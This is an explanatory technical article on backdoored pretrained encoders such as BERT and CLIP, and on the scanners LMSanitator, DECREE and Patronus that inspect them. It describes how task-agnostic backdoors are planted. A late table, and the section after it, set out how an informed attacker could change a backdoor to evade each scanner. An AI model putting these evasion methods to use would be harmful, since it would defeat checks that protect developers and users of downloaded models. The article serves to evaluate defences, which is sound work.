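# Adaptive attacks that evade scanning of pretrained encoders

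## What is a backdoored encoder, and what does an informed attacker know?

A pretrained encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers that other programs can use. Google's language model BERT is one, and the image encoder in OpenAI's CLIP is another. Training an encoder from scratch takes a lot of data and computing, so most developers download one from a public site and build their own system on top of it. Whoever made the file may have hidden a backdoor in it, a behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Every system built on that encoder can inherit the backdoor.

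Some defenders therefore run a scanner, which inspects the encoder before use and classifies it as clean or backdoored. Each scanner relies on a pattern that known backdoors share. An attacker who knows the pattern can try to build a backdoor without it, which security researchers call an adaptive attack. A buyer mainly needs to know how well a scanner detects these attacks, and that depends on how an encoder's output becomes a decision.

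### From vectors to labels

BERT cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and puts a classification token, CLS, in front of them. It outputs one vector per token, 768 numbers long in the base version and 1,024 in the large one. The CLS vector serves as a summary of the whole text. A developer who wants to sort film reviews into positive and negative puts a small classifier, the head, on top of that vector. The head may be a single linear layer that multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds a constant and picks the label with the highest score. Named entity recognition, which marks the names of people and places, instead uses the vectors of all the ordinary tokens. A developer can also wrap the review in a template such as "It was a ___ movie", put a MASK token in the gap, and use the encoder's vector at that position to predict a word that stands for a label.

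In each case the head receives only the vectors, not the text itself. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) bases an attack on this. Once the head is fixed, an attacker who controls the vector also determines the label.

Developers adapt an encoder to their task in two main ways. Fine-tuning trains the encoder's weights together with a randomly initialized head. Prompt-tuning freezes the encoder and trains a small added input. One variant, P-tuning, places trainable vectors among the word vectors at the encoder's input, which amount to about 0.01% of the parameters that fine-tuning would change. P-tuning v2 adds more vectors before every attention layer, bringing the share to between 0.1% and 3%. In *LMSanitator* (2023), which presents a scanner for language encoders, Wei, Meng and colleagues argue that prompt-tuning is more dangerous because nothing overwrites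 the frozen weights and one encoder usually serves many tasks. Fine-tuning does not reliably remove backdoors either. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) reports a backdoor in BERT that still succeeded 99.1% of the time after fine-tuning on film reviews.

### Two aims in one objective

Older backdoors tie a trigger to a label, so the attacker has to know the task in advance. A task-agnostic backdoor instead ties the trigger to a vector the attacker picks, such as one made entirely of ones. The attacker trains the encoder to output this vector for any text that contains the trigger, so a classification head returns the same label whatever the text is about. Mapping many different inputs to nearly the same vector is called representation collapse. The encoder also has to keep producing normal vectors for text without the trigger, or the developer will notice that it performs badly.

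Wei and colleagues write the two aims as one optimisation, and Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Patronus*, a later scanner, spell it out for several triggers. Put together, the attacker looks for weights θ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \lambda_e \sum_{i} \mathbb{E}_{x}\, L_e\big(f(x \oplus t_i;\theta),\, v_i\big)\; +\; \lambda_u\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\, L_u\big(f(x;\theta)\big)$$

Here f is the encoder, x a clean text, x ⊕ tᵢ the same text with trigger i inserted, and vᵢ the target vector for that trigger. The first loss measures how far the encoder's output for triggered text is from the target vector. The second grows as the encoder's behaviour on clean text gets worse, and the two λ's set the balance between them. An informed attacker can add a third term that penalises whatever the scanner checks for, though this usually makes the other two losses somewhat worse.

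Three attacks of this form recur as test cases. NeuBA ("neuron-level backdoor attack"), by Zhang and colleagues, aims at the CLS vector in language encoders. It preserves clean behaviour by continuing the encoder's ordinary pretraining, in which the network guesses hidden words. POR ("predefined output representation"), by Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, also usually aims at CLS, though it can aim at the ordinary tokens or their average. Its second term instead penalises any drift from the vectors that a frozen copy of the clean encoder produces. BToP, by Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, aims at the MASK vector, so it threatens classifiers that use a template. Like NeuBA, it uses hidden-word guessing to preserve clean behaviour. Wei and colleagues call the target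 vector in all three attacks a "predefined vector", or PV.

The choice of second term can noticeably affect accuracy on downstream tasks. Wei and colleagues prompt-tuned RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT, on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy was 76.9% with a clean encoder, 75.5% with a POR backdoor and 70.2% with a NeuBA backdoor. They suspect that NeuBA also sends some clean sentences to a target vector. In most of their comparisons, though, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, too little to reveal a backdoor.

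*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) describes a closely related attack on image encoders, with the same two aims. Here, though, the attacker chooses a downstream task and a class beforehand, such as the stop sign in traffic-sign recognition, and collects at least one picture of that class to steer triggered images towards. This makes the attack less general than a task-agnostic one.

### Why one target vector is rarely enough

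An attacker who plants a target vector doesn't know which label it will produce, because the head doesn't exist yet and will start from random weights. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the same backdoored BERT with several random seeds, the triggers' labels changed between runs. With a single target vector, an attacker who wants spam to pass as normal mail may find that every message containing the trigger is classified as spam.

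Attackers plant several target vectors and spread them out, with six in NeuBA and BToP and eight or nine in POR. Shen and colleagues explain the reasoning for two labels. A linear head scores a vector v as Wv + b. The attacker can't change W or b, but flipping the sign of the vector gives −Wv + b, which is as near to the reversed scores as the attacker can get. Opposite vectors therefore tend to get opposite labels. For more labels, they compared two layouts, a gradual staircase from all minus ones to all ones and the eight corners of a cube. Averaged over ten repetitions, the corners reached 95% of the labels in a news task with four topics, and the staircase reached 75%. In a task with nine classes, the corners reached 67.8% and the staircase 45.6%. Using sixteen corners raised the 67.8% to 82%.

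Wei and colleagues say that target vectors are usually orthogonal (at right angles to one another), because two vectors that point the same way would probably get the same label, which would waste one of them. But Xu and colleagues' six vectors form three pairs of exact opposites, and only vectors from different pairs are orthogonal. No two of Shen and colleagues' eight corners are orthogonal.

### From a model hub to a broken spam filter

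Both Shen and colleagues and Wei and colleagues illustrate the threat with a spam filter. The attacker takes a clean encoder, plants the target vectors and publishes the result on Hugging Face, a public hub for models, perhaps claiming that it suits spam detection especially well. Wei and colleagues needed only one consumer graphics card to backdoor RoBERTa-base in under 25 minutes and RoBERTa-large in under 70. Shen and colleagues tested the upload step with models openly labelled as backdoored, and Hugging Face confirmed that the threat was serious.

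A mail provider downloads the encoder, tunes it on labelled mail and finds that its accuracy looks fine. In Zhang and colleagues' test on the Enron email collection, filters built on backdoored BERT and on the original both had an F1 score of 98.7 on clean mail (F1 balances missed spam against false alarms). The attacker then sends the filter a few messages with each trigger and notes which triggers make it label them "not spam". The attacker adds one of those triggers to every later message.

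Success rates vary widely. Zhang and colleagues got 92.5% of triggered spam past the BERT filter and 100% past one based on RoBERTa, counting only the best trigger for each label. Wei and colleagues, who prompt-tuned on the same collection, measured rates of 26.6% to 98.8% for POR and 13.1% to 59.8% for NeuBA, depending on the encoder. The length of emails also makes them harder to attack. In Shen and colleagues' tests, a POR trigger had to appear about five times on average to change the label of an Enron message, and once to change that of a one-sentence film review.

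### What each side controls and knows

Before the upload, the attacker controls the training text, the weights, the triggers and the target vectors. Jia and colleagues distinguish two attackers: a provider who trains the encoder, and a third party who alters someone else's clean encoder and republishes it, possibly without access to the original training data. After the upload, the person who downloads the encoder chooses the task, the labelled data, the head and the tuning method. The attacker sees none of these choices and can only query the finished system.

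Zhao and colleagues describe a defender who has the complete encoder on a local machine and a small amount of clean text, but neither the poisoned training data nor the list of triggers. LMSanitator works with only 2,000 clean sentences.

An informed attacker also knows the scanner's procedure, the quantities it optimises and the thresholds it applies. This assumption is realistic because the code for LMSanitator and Patronus is public. The attacker can privately run the scanner and adjust the encoder until it passes, then publish it.

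But the attacker has to fix the encoder's weights before releasing the file, and the defender makes some choices afterwards. These scanners work by inversion, an optimisation that searches for an unknown trigger or target vector. In LMSanitator, the search depends on random seeds, the places where trial inputs are inserted and the sample of clean sentences, so an encoder that passed a hundred private scans may still fail the next one. A defender who keeps the defaults loses much of this secrecy, because LMSanitator's published algorithm counts seeds up from 0 and takes its clean sentences from WikiText, a public corpus that the POR and BToP attacks also use.

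### How success and detection are counted

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the downstream system gets wrong. Xu and colleagues count only inputs that the classifier labelled correctly without a trigger, so that ordinary mistakes don't inflate the rate. They count an attack as successful if any one of the planted triggers changes the answer, as do Wei and colleagues, who use six triggers.

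That rule raises the reported rate, sometimes by a lot. If a task has two equally common labels and two triggers that each force a different label, each trigger can fool the classifier on only half the inputs, since the other half already have that label, yet the any-one rule gives 100%. Six independent triggers that each work 30% of the time would score 88%. Shen and colleagues tested six triggers one by one in an encoder that the NeuBA team had uploaded to Hugging Face. One worked 98.7% of the time, the other five between 6.5% and 29.8%, and the average was 31.0%. The any-one rule is fair to an attacker who can resend a message or has already learned which trigger to use, but it greatly overstates the success rate of an attacker who has one attempt and must guess.

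The targeted success rate is stricter. Wei and colleagues give the finished classifier a trigger by itself, note the label, and then count how many triggered inputs receive that label. The two rates can differ. A backdoor that moves vectors at random still causes errors, but the attacker can't choose which ones, and the spam sender needs that control.

Defenders measure a scanner by its detection rate, which is the share of backdoored encoders it flags, and by its false positives, which are clean encoders it flags by mistake. Overall accuracy combines both. Wei and colleagues report 92.8% accuracy for LMSanitator on 960 models, half of them clean. Their detailed counts add up to 440 of 480 backdoored models flagged (91.7%) and 29 of 480 clean ones (6.0%). On a hub where one encoder in a hundred was backdoored, a scanner with those rates would raise roughly six false alarms for every backdoored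 encoder it flagged.

Trigger recall is the share of all planted triggers, or target vectors, that the search recovers. It can be well below the detection rate, because finding one is enough to flag a model. Patronus flagged 435 of 436 backdoored models, but in a separate test Zhao and colleagues recovered on average only 86% of whole-word triggers. Recall doesn't matter to a developer who discards a flagged encoder, but it does to one who keeps it and filters the incoming text, because every missed trigger still works.

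## How do scanners decide that an encoder is backdoored?

Inversion relies on gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would change the output. A defender can calculate them from the encoder's file alone. If the encoder responds to a trigger, a program that follows the gradients for many small steps can turn an arbitrary input into one with the same effect as the trigger.

The method is easier to apply to images than to text, because pixel values can change by small amounts and words can't. LMSanitator, DECREE and Patronus all look for representation collapse. However, LMSanitator searches for a target vector, DECREE for an image patch and Patronus for a trigger word, so they rely on different assumptions about the attack.

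### LMSanitator: searching for the target vector

The first layer of a language encoder replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. A gradient-based search can adjust these numbers gradually, which it can't do with words, so Wei and colleagues search among embeddings. They don't try to identify the trigger word because they only want to find the vector that the encoder outputs when the backdoor is activated.

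Wei and colleagues also tried searching for the trigger words, using an earlier scanner called PICCOLO. They planted six POR backdoors in each of twelve encoders and gave PICCOLO 20 attempts on each encoder. It converged eight times in total and never found a real trigger. LMSanitator, also with 20 attempts, found at least one real target vector in every encoder. The comparison is a little unfair, because PICCOLO targets backdoors tied to a particular label. The researchers had to switch off its final check, which needs a backdoor in the classifier head.

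LMSanitator relies on two regularities. When Wei and colleagues inserted 200 random words, one at a time, into a sentence from a film review, the CLS vector stayed in roughly the same region, but a trigger word moved it far away. When they inserted the same trigger into 200 different sentences, the previously scattered vectors clustered around one point.

To look for both effects, the program runs two frozen copies of the encoder on the same batch of clean sentences. One copy gets the sentences unchanged. For the other, the program inserts seven trainable embeddings at a random position among each sentence's embeddings. Only these seven change during the search. Most words have one to three tokens, so seven embeddings leave room for a trigger of up to three words.

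The search minimises a sum of losses. The distance loss rewards embeddings that move the output away from its normal position:

$$\mathcal{L}_D = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(F_{\mathrm{tar}}(x),\,F_{\mathrm{aux}}(x)\big)$$

Here F_tar is the output with the seven embeddings inserted, F_aux is the output without them, and MSE is the average squared difference between the two vectors. The diversity loss rewards embeddings that make the outputs for different sentences alike:

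$$\mathcal{L}_{div} = -\,\mathrm{Entropy}\Big(\big(\mathrm{Stack}\{F_{\mathrm{tar}}(x);\,x\in\mathcal{B}\}\big)^{T}\Big)$$

LMSanitator runs a batch of sentences through the encoder and uses entropy to measure how evenly the values in each of the 768 or 1,024 output dimensions are spread over the sentences. Entropy is highest when every sentence gives the same value. For 32 sentences the maximum is ln 32, about 3.466, and by default LMSanitator rejects candidates that score below 3.446. A candidate therefore passes only if the 32 outputs are very close together.

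A third term, the path loss, discourages the search from finding the same target vector again and again:

$$\mathcal{L}_P = -\max_i\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(F_{\mathrm{tar}},\,c_i\big)$$

The cᵢ are the candidates found so far. As printed, the formula is a bit odd. The maximum picks out the candidate that is already farthest away, while the stated purpose would seem to call for the nearest one. The term helps all the same. On BERT-base, LMSanitator needed 53 attempts to find three different target vectors, and a version without the path loss had found only two after 1,000. The full objective is

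$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_D\mathcal{L}_D + \lambda_{div}\mathcal{L}_{div} + \lambda_P\mathcal{L}_P$$

with default weights of 1, 1 and 0.5.

Most inversion attempts fail because small changes to the inserted embeddings usually have almost no effect on the loss. When Wei and colleagues planted a single target vector in RoBERTa-large, basic inversion converged about once in 20 attempts. LMSanitator therefore restarts many times from different parts of the vocabulary. It takes large steps until the gradient becomes steep, then divides the step size by 100.

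Two filters then remove false candidates. One discards any candidate whose inserted embeddings contain values outside the range of the encoder's real word embeddings, since extreme inputs can produce strange outputs even in a clean encoder. The other applies the entropy limit, because some inputs push a clean encoder's output far away without making its outputs for different sentences alike. If any candidate remains after 30 attempts, LMSanitator classifies the encoder as backdoored.

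Wei and colleagues found that each encoder architecture needed its own cut-offs, so they trained five BToP-backdoored models per architecture and adjusted the settings on those. The required distance is five times as large for RoBERTa-base as for RoBERTa-large. A defender with an unfamiliar architecture would have to repeat this work or trust the defaults.

#### Where LMSanitator's errors fall

The 92.8% accuracy over 960 models is an average across four encoders and four attacks, with 30 backdoored models for each combination. Wei and colleagues made the clean models by fine-tuning copies of the original encoders on ordinary tasks. POR-NER is the form of POR that targets the ordinary tokens.

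| Encoder | POR missed | NeuBA missed | BToP missed | POR-NER missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 2 of 30 | 11 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 8 of 120 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 13 of 120 |
| BERT-large | 0 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 8 of 120 |
| BERT-base | 0 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 0 of 120 |

LMSanitator made 27 of its 40 misses on RoBERTa-large, where it missed more than a third of the NeuBA models and over 40% of the POR-NER models, even though none of these attackers had tried to evade it. Wei and colleagues conclude that the search converges less easily on large encoders, and they recommend more attempts on them. The two large encoders also had 16 of the 29 false positives, although Wei and colleagues say false positives are more common on the smaller encoders, which is true of RoBERTa but not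 of BERT.

Of the 29 false positives, 24 occurred when LMSanitator examined the CLS vector and five when it examined the MASK vector or the ordinary tokens. In each test, LMSanitator examined the position that the attack targeted. But a defender doesn't know which position an attacker chose, so a thorough scan has to cover all three and will produce the false positives of each.

Once LMSanitator has flagged an encoder, a developer who wants to keep it can run a longer search for the remaining target vectors. Wei and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts on each of 42 backdoored models, covering twelve encoder types, and recovered 239 of the 252 target vectors (94.8%). They would have recovered 228 if they had stopped after 200 consecutive attempts without a new vector. They also scanned two encoders that the NeuBA team had put on Hugging Face and found 11 of the 12 target vectors, missing one in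 BERT. The searches also found extra vectors that nobody had planned, at least one of which was a blend that appears when a text contains two triggers.

On one consumer graphics card, reaching a verdict took 6 to 17 minutes for eleven of the twelve encoder types and 44 minutes for the slowest, XLNet-large. The long search took about three and a half hours to a full day.

#### Checking inputs while the system runs

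The recovered vectors also let the developer screen incoming texts. For each text, LMSanitator takes the vector F that the encoder has produced anyway and compares it with each recovered target vector, looking only at plus and minus signs:

$$N_{match}=\sum_{n=1}^{d}\mathbf{1}\{\mathrm{sign}(F^{n})=\mathrm{sign}(PV^{n})\}$$

If more than 80% of the signs match (at least 615 of 768), the program treats the text as triggered. It deletes one word at a time, then longer runs of words, until the match disappears, and passes the shortened text to the classifier. For most encoders, this check adds roughly a tenth to the running time on clean texts.

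Wei and colleagues calculate that a clean text would pass the 80% mark with a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁶ if each sign were an independent coin toss. But the dimensions of a real encoder's output depend on each other, so the measured match rates are better evidence. In most experiments, clean texts matched on fewer than 70% of signs and triggered texts on more than 90%.

With the check in place, the attack success rate fell below 5% in 50 of 72 experiments and below 1% in 40. These are best-case figures, because Wei and colleagues added any target vectors that the search had missed before they measured the rate. They reasoned that an attacker wouldn't know which vectors those were, but an attacker who tests every trigger on the finished system, like the spam sender, would find out.

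The check also requires a frozen encoder. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored RoBERTa-base on 6,000 news articles, its outputs for triggered texts drifted far from the target vector. The outputs stayed close to that vector under prompt-tuning, which keeps the encoder frozen.

LMSanitator assumes that

- different texts with the same trigger produce almost the same output vector;
- this vector lies far from the ones the texts would normally produce;
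- seven neighbouring embeddings with ordinary values can set off the backdoor;
- the attacker used the output position that the defender examines;
- the search can reach at least one target vector in 30 attempts;
- for the check on incoming texts, nobody changes the encoder's weights after the scan.

### DECREE: searching for the smallest patch

For image encoders, a scanner can search for the trigger. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) presents DECREE, which looks for a small patch that makes the encoder produce similar embeddings for all images.

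A defender could train a classifier on top of the encoder and check it with an existing scanner for image classifiers. Feng and colleagues tested this with two such scanners, Neural Cleanse and ABS. The backdoor in their encoder moved the vectors of triggered pictures towards that of a photograph of the digit one from a collection of house numbers. Both scanners flagged a house-number classifier built on the encoder, but judged classifiers for everyday objects and traffic signs clean, because their training data didn't include the attacker's target. A defender would therefore have to guess the attacker's task to detect the backdoor. There is also no classifier to scan when people use CLIP without further training, by picking the caption whose vector is closest to the picture's.

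DECREE compares the encoder's vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Feng and colleagues measured the average similarity of 1,024 random pictures with and without a trigger:

| Encoder | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Backdoored | 0.24 | 0.99 |

Adding the same patch to every picture makes the pictures slightly more alike, so a small rise in similarity is expected in the clean encoder. In the backdoored encoder, the patch makes the outputs for different pictures nearly identical. The two encoders look much the same without the trigger, so a scanner has to find the patch or a substitute for it.

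In principle, a large enough patch would make any encoder's outputs alike, since a patch that covers the whole picture leaves nothing else to see. The size of the patch therefore has to decide the matter. DECREE optimises a pattern t and a mask m, which sets how far the pattern replaces each pixel of a picture x:

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot t$$

It then looks for the smallest mask that brings the average similarity within a batch of N pictures above 0.99:

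$$\min_{m,\,t}\;\|m\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad -\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\cos\big(E(x'_p),\,E(x'_q)\big)<-0.99$$

E is the encoder, and ‖m‖₁ is the sum of all the mask's values. In Feng and colleagues' printed formula, m is instead the share of the original pixel that remains. Minimising ‖m‖₁ would then make the patch larger, so they must intend the version given here.

DECREE divides the size of the mask it finds by the largest possible size of an input picture, measured the same way. If the ratio is below 0.1, meaning the patch takes up less than roughly a tenth of the picture, DECREE classifies the encoder as backdoored. A scan takes 15 to 20 seconds. The older scanners take two to ten minutes, after more than an hour spent training the classifier.

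The search needs some clean pictures. Feng and colleagues normally used less than 10% of the encoder's own pretraining data, but for encoders trained on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, they could also separate clean encoders from backdoored ones with pictures from another collection, STL-10. OpenAI hasn't published CLIP's training data, so every CLIP test had to use outside pictures.

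In a test on 444 encoders, DECREE flagged 330 of the 333 backdoored ones (99.1%) and 2 of the 111 clean ones (1.8%). The three it missed were CLIP encoders in which the attacker had tied the trigger to captions instead of a picture. Feng and colleagues explain that an attacker can use several captions for the same object, such as "a picture of truck" and "a nice photo of truck", so the embeddings of triggered pictures cluster less tightly. They note that a slightly higher threshold would have caught all three, but they could only see that after looking at the results.

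The test also included only strong backdoors. For picture targets, an encoder qualified only if its attack succeeded at least 99% of the time on the intended classifier. For caption targets, it had to reach a minimum score on another measure of backdoor strength. The detection rate is therefore weak evidence of how often scanning would catch attackers who accept a weaker backdoor.

Feng and colleagues state that DECREE covers vision encoders and triggers that are static (the same on every picture) and universal (effective on pictures of every class except the target). It can't handle text triggers. They also warn that it may fail on triggers that spread over the whole picture and on stealthier attacks.

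DECREE assumes that

- pictures with the trigger produce vectors with an average similarity above 0.99;
- one fixed patch has this effect on every kind of picture;
- the patch can be small;
- no equally small patch has the same effect on a clean encoder.

### Patronus: searching for the trigger word

Zhao and colleagues object to LMSanitator's reliance on output vectors because the target vectors drift when a language encoder is fine-tuned. The attacker's trigger word stays the same, so a defender who knows it can block it with a simple filter before and after fine-tuning. Patronus therefore searches for the trigger word, which LMSanitator was designed to avoid doing.

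It starts from the same two regularities and adds a third, that different triggers lead to clearly separate outputs. Measurements on BERT support the first two. Inserting a trigger word into a sentence left a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the original in a clean encoder, but only 0.08 in a backdoored one. Different sentences with triggers had a similarity to each other of 0.65 in the clean encoder and 0.99 in the backdoored one. BERT's outputs for ordinary sentences are much more alike than the outputs of DECREE's image encoders for ordinary pictures, so the gap between normal behaviour and collapse is smaller.

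Zhao and colleagues combine three quantities into one loss, each a product of cosine similarities:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{L_{DS}\cdot L_{IC}}{L_{IR}}$$

L_DS compares sentences with and without a candidate trigger, L_IC compares different sentences with the same candidate, and L_IR compares sentences with different candidates. The search should lower the first similarity, raise the second and lower the third. Read literally, though, minimising this fraction has the intended effect only for L_DS, because it would also make sentences with the same trigger less similar and those with different triggers more similar.

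The version in their appendix makes more sense. It's a contrastive loss, a standard formula for pulling members of a group together and pushing groups apart:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{i}\frac{-1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(v_i\cdot v_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a\in A(i)}\exp(v_i\cdot v_a/\tau)}$$

Each vᵢ is the encoder's output for sentence i. P(i) contains the other sentences in the same group, and A(i) contains every sentence except i. The constant τ controls how much small differences affect the loss. With the default of eight candidate triggers, there are nine groups, one for each candidate and one for the clean sentences. The loss is low if the outputs for each candidate's sentences form a tight cluster away from all the others, as they would with a set of real triggers.

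To improve a candidate, Patronus uses the gradient to estimate how much the loss would change if each word in the vocabulary took its place:

$$\tilde{t}_k=\arg\min_{w\in V}\,(e_w-e_{t_k})^{T}\,\nabla_{e_{t_k}}\mathcal{L}$$

Here e_w is the embedding of the possible replacement and e_{t_k} is that of the current candidate. The estimate is a linear approximation, so the program calculates the true loss for the five most promising words. It keeps the three best combinations of candidates, because a word that looks second-best now may turn out better once the others have changed. After each round, it removes the triggers it has found from the vocabulary and searches again.

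Rare words are harder to search for because BERT splits them into several tokens. "Pulchritude" becomes four, and replacing these one by one would mostly produce nonsense. For whole words, Patronus therefore searches a separate dictionary of 7,000 entries, each up to six tokens long, and can't return a word outside it.

#### Two tests for each candidate

A low loss isn't enough to identify a trigger, so Patronus also inserts each suspicious word into clean sentences. It counts the word as a trigger only if the modified sentences have a similarity below 0.4 to their originals and above 0.9 to one another. This test doesn't use the third regularity, because Patronus checks the words one at a time.

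Zhao and colleagues chose the two thresholds using a sample of normal words and real triggers, and these thresholds classified 98.7% of that sample correctly. On GPT-Neo, a text-generating model with 1.3 billion parameters, the same thresholds classified 95.3% correctly.

#### What the 436 models show

Zhao and colleagues report several figures for detection recall, their main result. The best is 99.8%, from the detailed counts, where 435 of 436 models were detected and the one miss was a DeBERTa model carrying NeuBA. The abstract and the list of contributions give lower figures. The list gives at least 98.3% across the 436 models, which is the average for DeBERTa, the lowest of the eight encoder families. The abstract gives a recall above 98.7%, a number that happens to equal the accuracy of the two thresholds on individual words, which is a different measurement.

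All 436 models had a backdoor, and Zhao and colleagues don't report a false positive rate for clean encoders. A program that flagged every model would therefore have scored 436 out of 436. The threshold test is only indirect evidence that false positives are rare, because it used a random sample of normal words. A real scan picks out the words in the vocabulary that look most like triggers, which is a much harder test for a clean encoder to pass. We won't know how strongly a positive result indicates a backdoor until someone runs Patronus on a few hundred clean encoders.

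Patronus needs only one round and one recovered trigger to reach a verdict. In a smaller test, one round recovered 46% to 71% of the triggers, depending on the attack, and five rounds recovered 83% to 92%. Recall also rose as Zhao and colleagues increased the number of candidates, and was best when that number reached the true number of triggers, which a defender won't know.

In the main recall test, five rounds found 98.9% to 100% of single-token triggers. Recall was lower for whole-word triggers, at 86.3% for NeuBA and 77.0% and 83.6% for two layouts of POR. The paper's text gives an average of 86%, which matches the NeuBA figure, but the three figures average 82%. Zhao and colleagues say this test covered 180 models and 1,080 triggers, but that count includes sixteen NeuBA versions of XLNet and BART, which they elsewhere call incompatible with NeuBA. On GPT-Neo, recall after five rounds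 was 77.8%, so the method may not work as well on larger text-generating models.

Knowing the trigger words seems to help after fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues took a BERT-based film review classifier that a POR trigger fooled every time and trained it on reviews that contained the recovered triggers but had the correct labels. The trigger then succeeded 7.7% of the time, close to the 8.0% error rate of a classifier built on a clean encoder and tested on the same inputs.

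#### The rerun of LMSanitator

Zhao and colleagues also compare Patronus with LMSanitator and find that Patronus performs better. In their tests, 100 rounds of LMSanitator recovered 90.5% to 92.5% of single-token triggers and 60.9% to 75.8% of whole words. LMSanitator was also slower, taking up to 104 hours for a set of 30 models, while five rounds of Patronus took at most 32 hours.

To make the methods comparable, however, Zhao and colleagues rebuilt LMSanitator to search for words, using the same kind of word replacement as Patronus. The original searches among embeddings because the search for words converges badly. It also counts target vectors, not words, and the 94.8% recall that Wei and colleagues report came after 1,000 attempts, not 100. The comparison suggests that the contrastive loss is better than LMSanitator's losses for finding words, but it doesn't establish that Patronus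 is better at detecting backdoored encoders, because it included neither the original LMSanitator nor any clean encoder.

Patronus assumes that

- the trigger is a token in the encoder's vocabulary or a word in the 7,000-word dictionary;
- this one word is enough to set off the backdoor wherever the attacker inserts it;
- the word brings the similarity to the original sentence below 0.4, and the similarity among triggered sentences above 0.9;
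- the encoder has several triggers whose outputs lie far apart, which guides the search.

### From assumption to evasion

The table lists each scanner's main assumptions and the changes that would make them false. Some of these changes would also weaken the attack. The last row applies to every scanner here because each one inspects the encoder only as the defender downloaded it.

| Scanner | Signal | Assumption | Change that would remove it |
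|---|---|---|---|
| LMSanitator | Outputs for a whole batch nearly coincide | Each trigger leads to a single output vector | Spread out the outputs of triggered texts |
| LMSanitator | Outputs move far from their normal position | Target vectors lie outside the normal range | Keep triggered outputs among the clean ones |
| LMSanitator | A search reaches a target vector within 30 attempts | The encoder has target vectors that are easy to reach | Plant fewer of them |
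| LMSanitator | A few inserted embeddings set off the backdoor | The trigger works like a short insertion | Use a sentence structure or a style as the trigger |
| LMSanitator, check on incoming texts | The signs of an output match a known target vector | The encoder stays frozen | None needed if the developer fine-tunes the encoder |
| DECREE | A patch makes different pictures almost identical to the encoder | Triggered pictures collapse onto one point | Spread out the outputs of triggered pictures |
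| DECREE | The patch takes up less than a tenth of the picture | The trigger is small and always the same | Spread the trigger over the picture, or vary it between pictures |
| Patronus | One word passes both similarity tests | A single word sets off the backdoor | Require a combination of words, or use a sentence structure |
| Patronus | Different candidates produce separate clusters | Different triggers have clearly different target vectors | Make the target vectors similar |
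| All three | The encoder reacts to a trigger during the scan | The backdoor is already active | Keep it inactive until fine-tuning |

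## What if triggered inputs no longer collapse onto one point?

Representation collapse lets the attacker control the label, but a scanner can look for it. An informed attacker may therefore settle for a partial collapse, loose enough to pass the scan but tight enough to decide many of the labels. Wei and colleagues built such backdoors to test LMSanitator, and their results show how much success the attacker has to give up.

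### Two properties that can fail separately

LMSanitator and Patronus both check that a trigger moves a text's vector far from its normal position (displacement) and brings the vectors of different texts together (collapse). Wei and colleagues define both by the distance d between an encoder's outputs. Let x and x′ be two clean texts, t a trigger, and w and w′ ordinary words. Displacement then means

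$$d(x\oplus w,\;x\oplus t)\;\gg\;d(x\oplus w,\;x\oplus w')$$

and collapse means

$$d(x\oplus t,\;x'\oplus t)\;\ll\;d(x,\;x')$$

Neither property implies the other. If a trigger moved every vector the same large distance in the same direction, the vectors would all be displaced but as far apart as before. If it gave every text the vector of one ordinary sentence, the vectors would collapse without landing anywhere unusual. Both scanners discard a candidate that lacks either property, which keeps false positives down but means an attacker only has to weaken one.

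Weakening either one works against the attack, because the classifier head has to give the altered vectors the right label. Suppose a triggered text x produces the vector v + e(x), where v is the target vector and e(x) is that text's own deviation. A linear head, with weights w and constants β for each label, prefers label a to label b if

$$\big[(w_a-w_b)\cdot v+(\beta_a-\beta_b)\big]+(w_a-w_b)\cdot e(x)>0$$

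The part in square brackets is the margin by which label a outscores label b on the target vector, and it is the same for every text. The last term varies from text to text. While the deviations are small compared with the margin, every triggered text gets label a. As they grow, some texts get another label, and the attacker can't predict which. Only the deviation along w_a − w_b can change the label from a to b, but the attacker doesn't know that direction, because the developer trains the head after downloading the encoder.

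Moving the triggered outputs back towards the clean ones causes a different problem. Say that the output is now a mixture, (1 − λ)v + λf(x), where f(x) is the vector the text would normally have. If the target vector wins the attacker's label by a margin M, and f(x) wins the correct label by a margin m(x), the attack works only as long as

$$\lambda<\frac{M}{M+m(x)}$$

Texts that clearly belong to their topic have a large m(x) and return to the correct label first, while ambiguous texts stay misclassified for longer. This is only a sketch, because real encoders may not mix vectors along a straight line, but it suggests that the attack's success rate should fall gradually.

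Hiding a backdoor doesn't always make it less reliable. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) includes a language model trained to hide its backdoor from detectors that use internal vectors. The model behaved as intended on all clean and triggered samples, yet the detectors performed worse. The difference is probably that an attacker who trains a complete model also trains the layers that use those vectors, while an attacker who trains only an encoder leaves the final layers to someone else.

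### Spreading the outputs apart

In the first of the two tests, Wei and colleagues modified POR and BToP by adding a penalty that grows as triggered outputs become more alike. They tried five penalty strengths for each attack and made 30 backdoored copies of RoBERTa-base at each strength. They scanned the copies with LMSanitator and then prompt-tuned them on AG News, a collection of news articles on four topics. The strengths differ between the two attacks, so the levels in the table can be compared only within the same attack.

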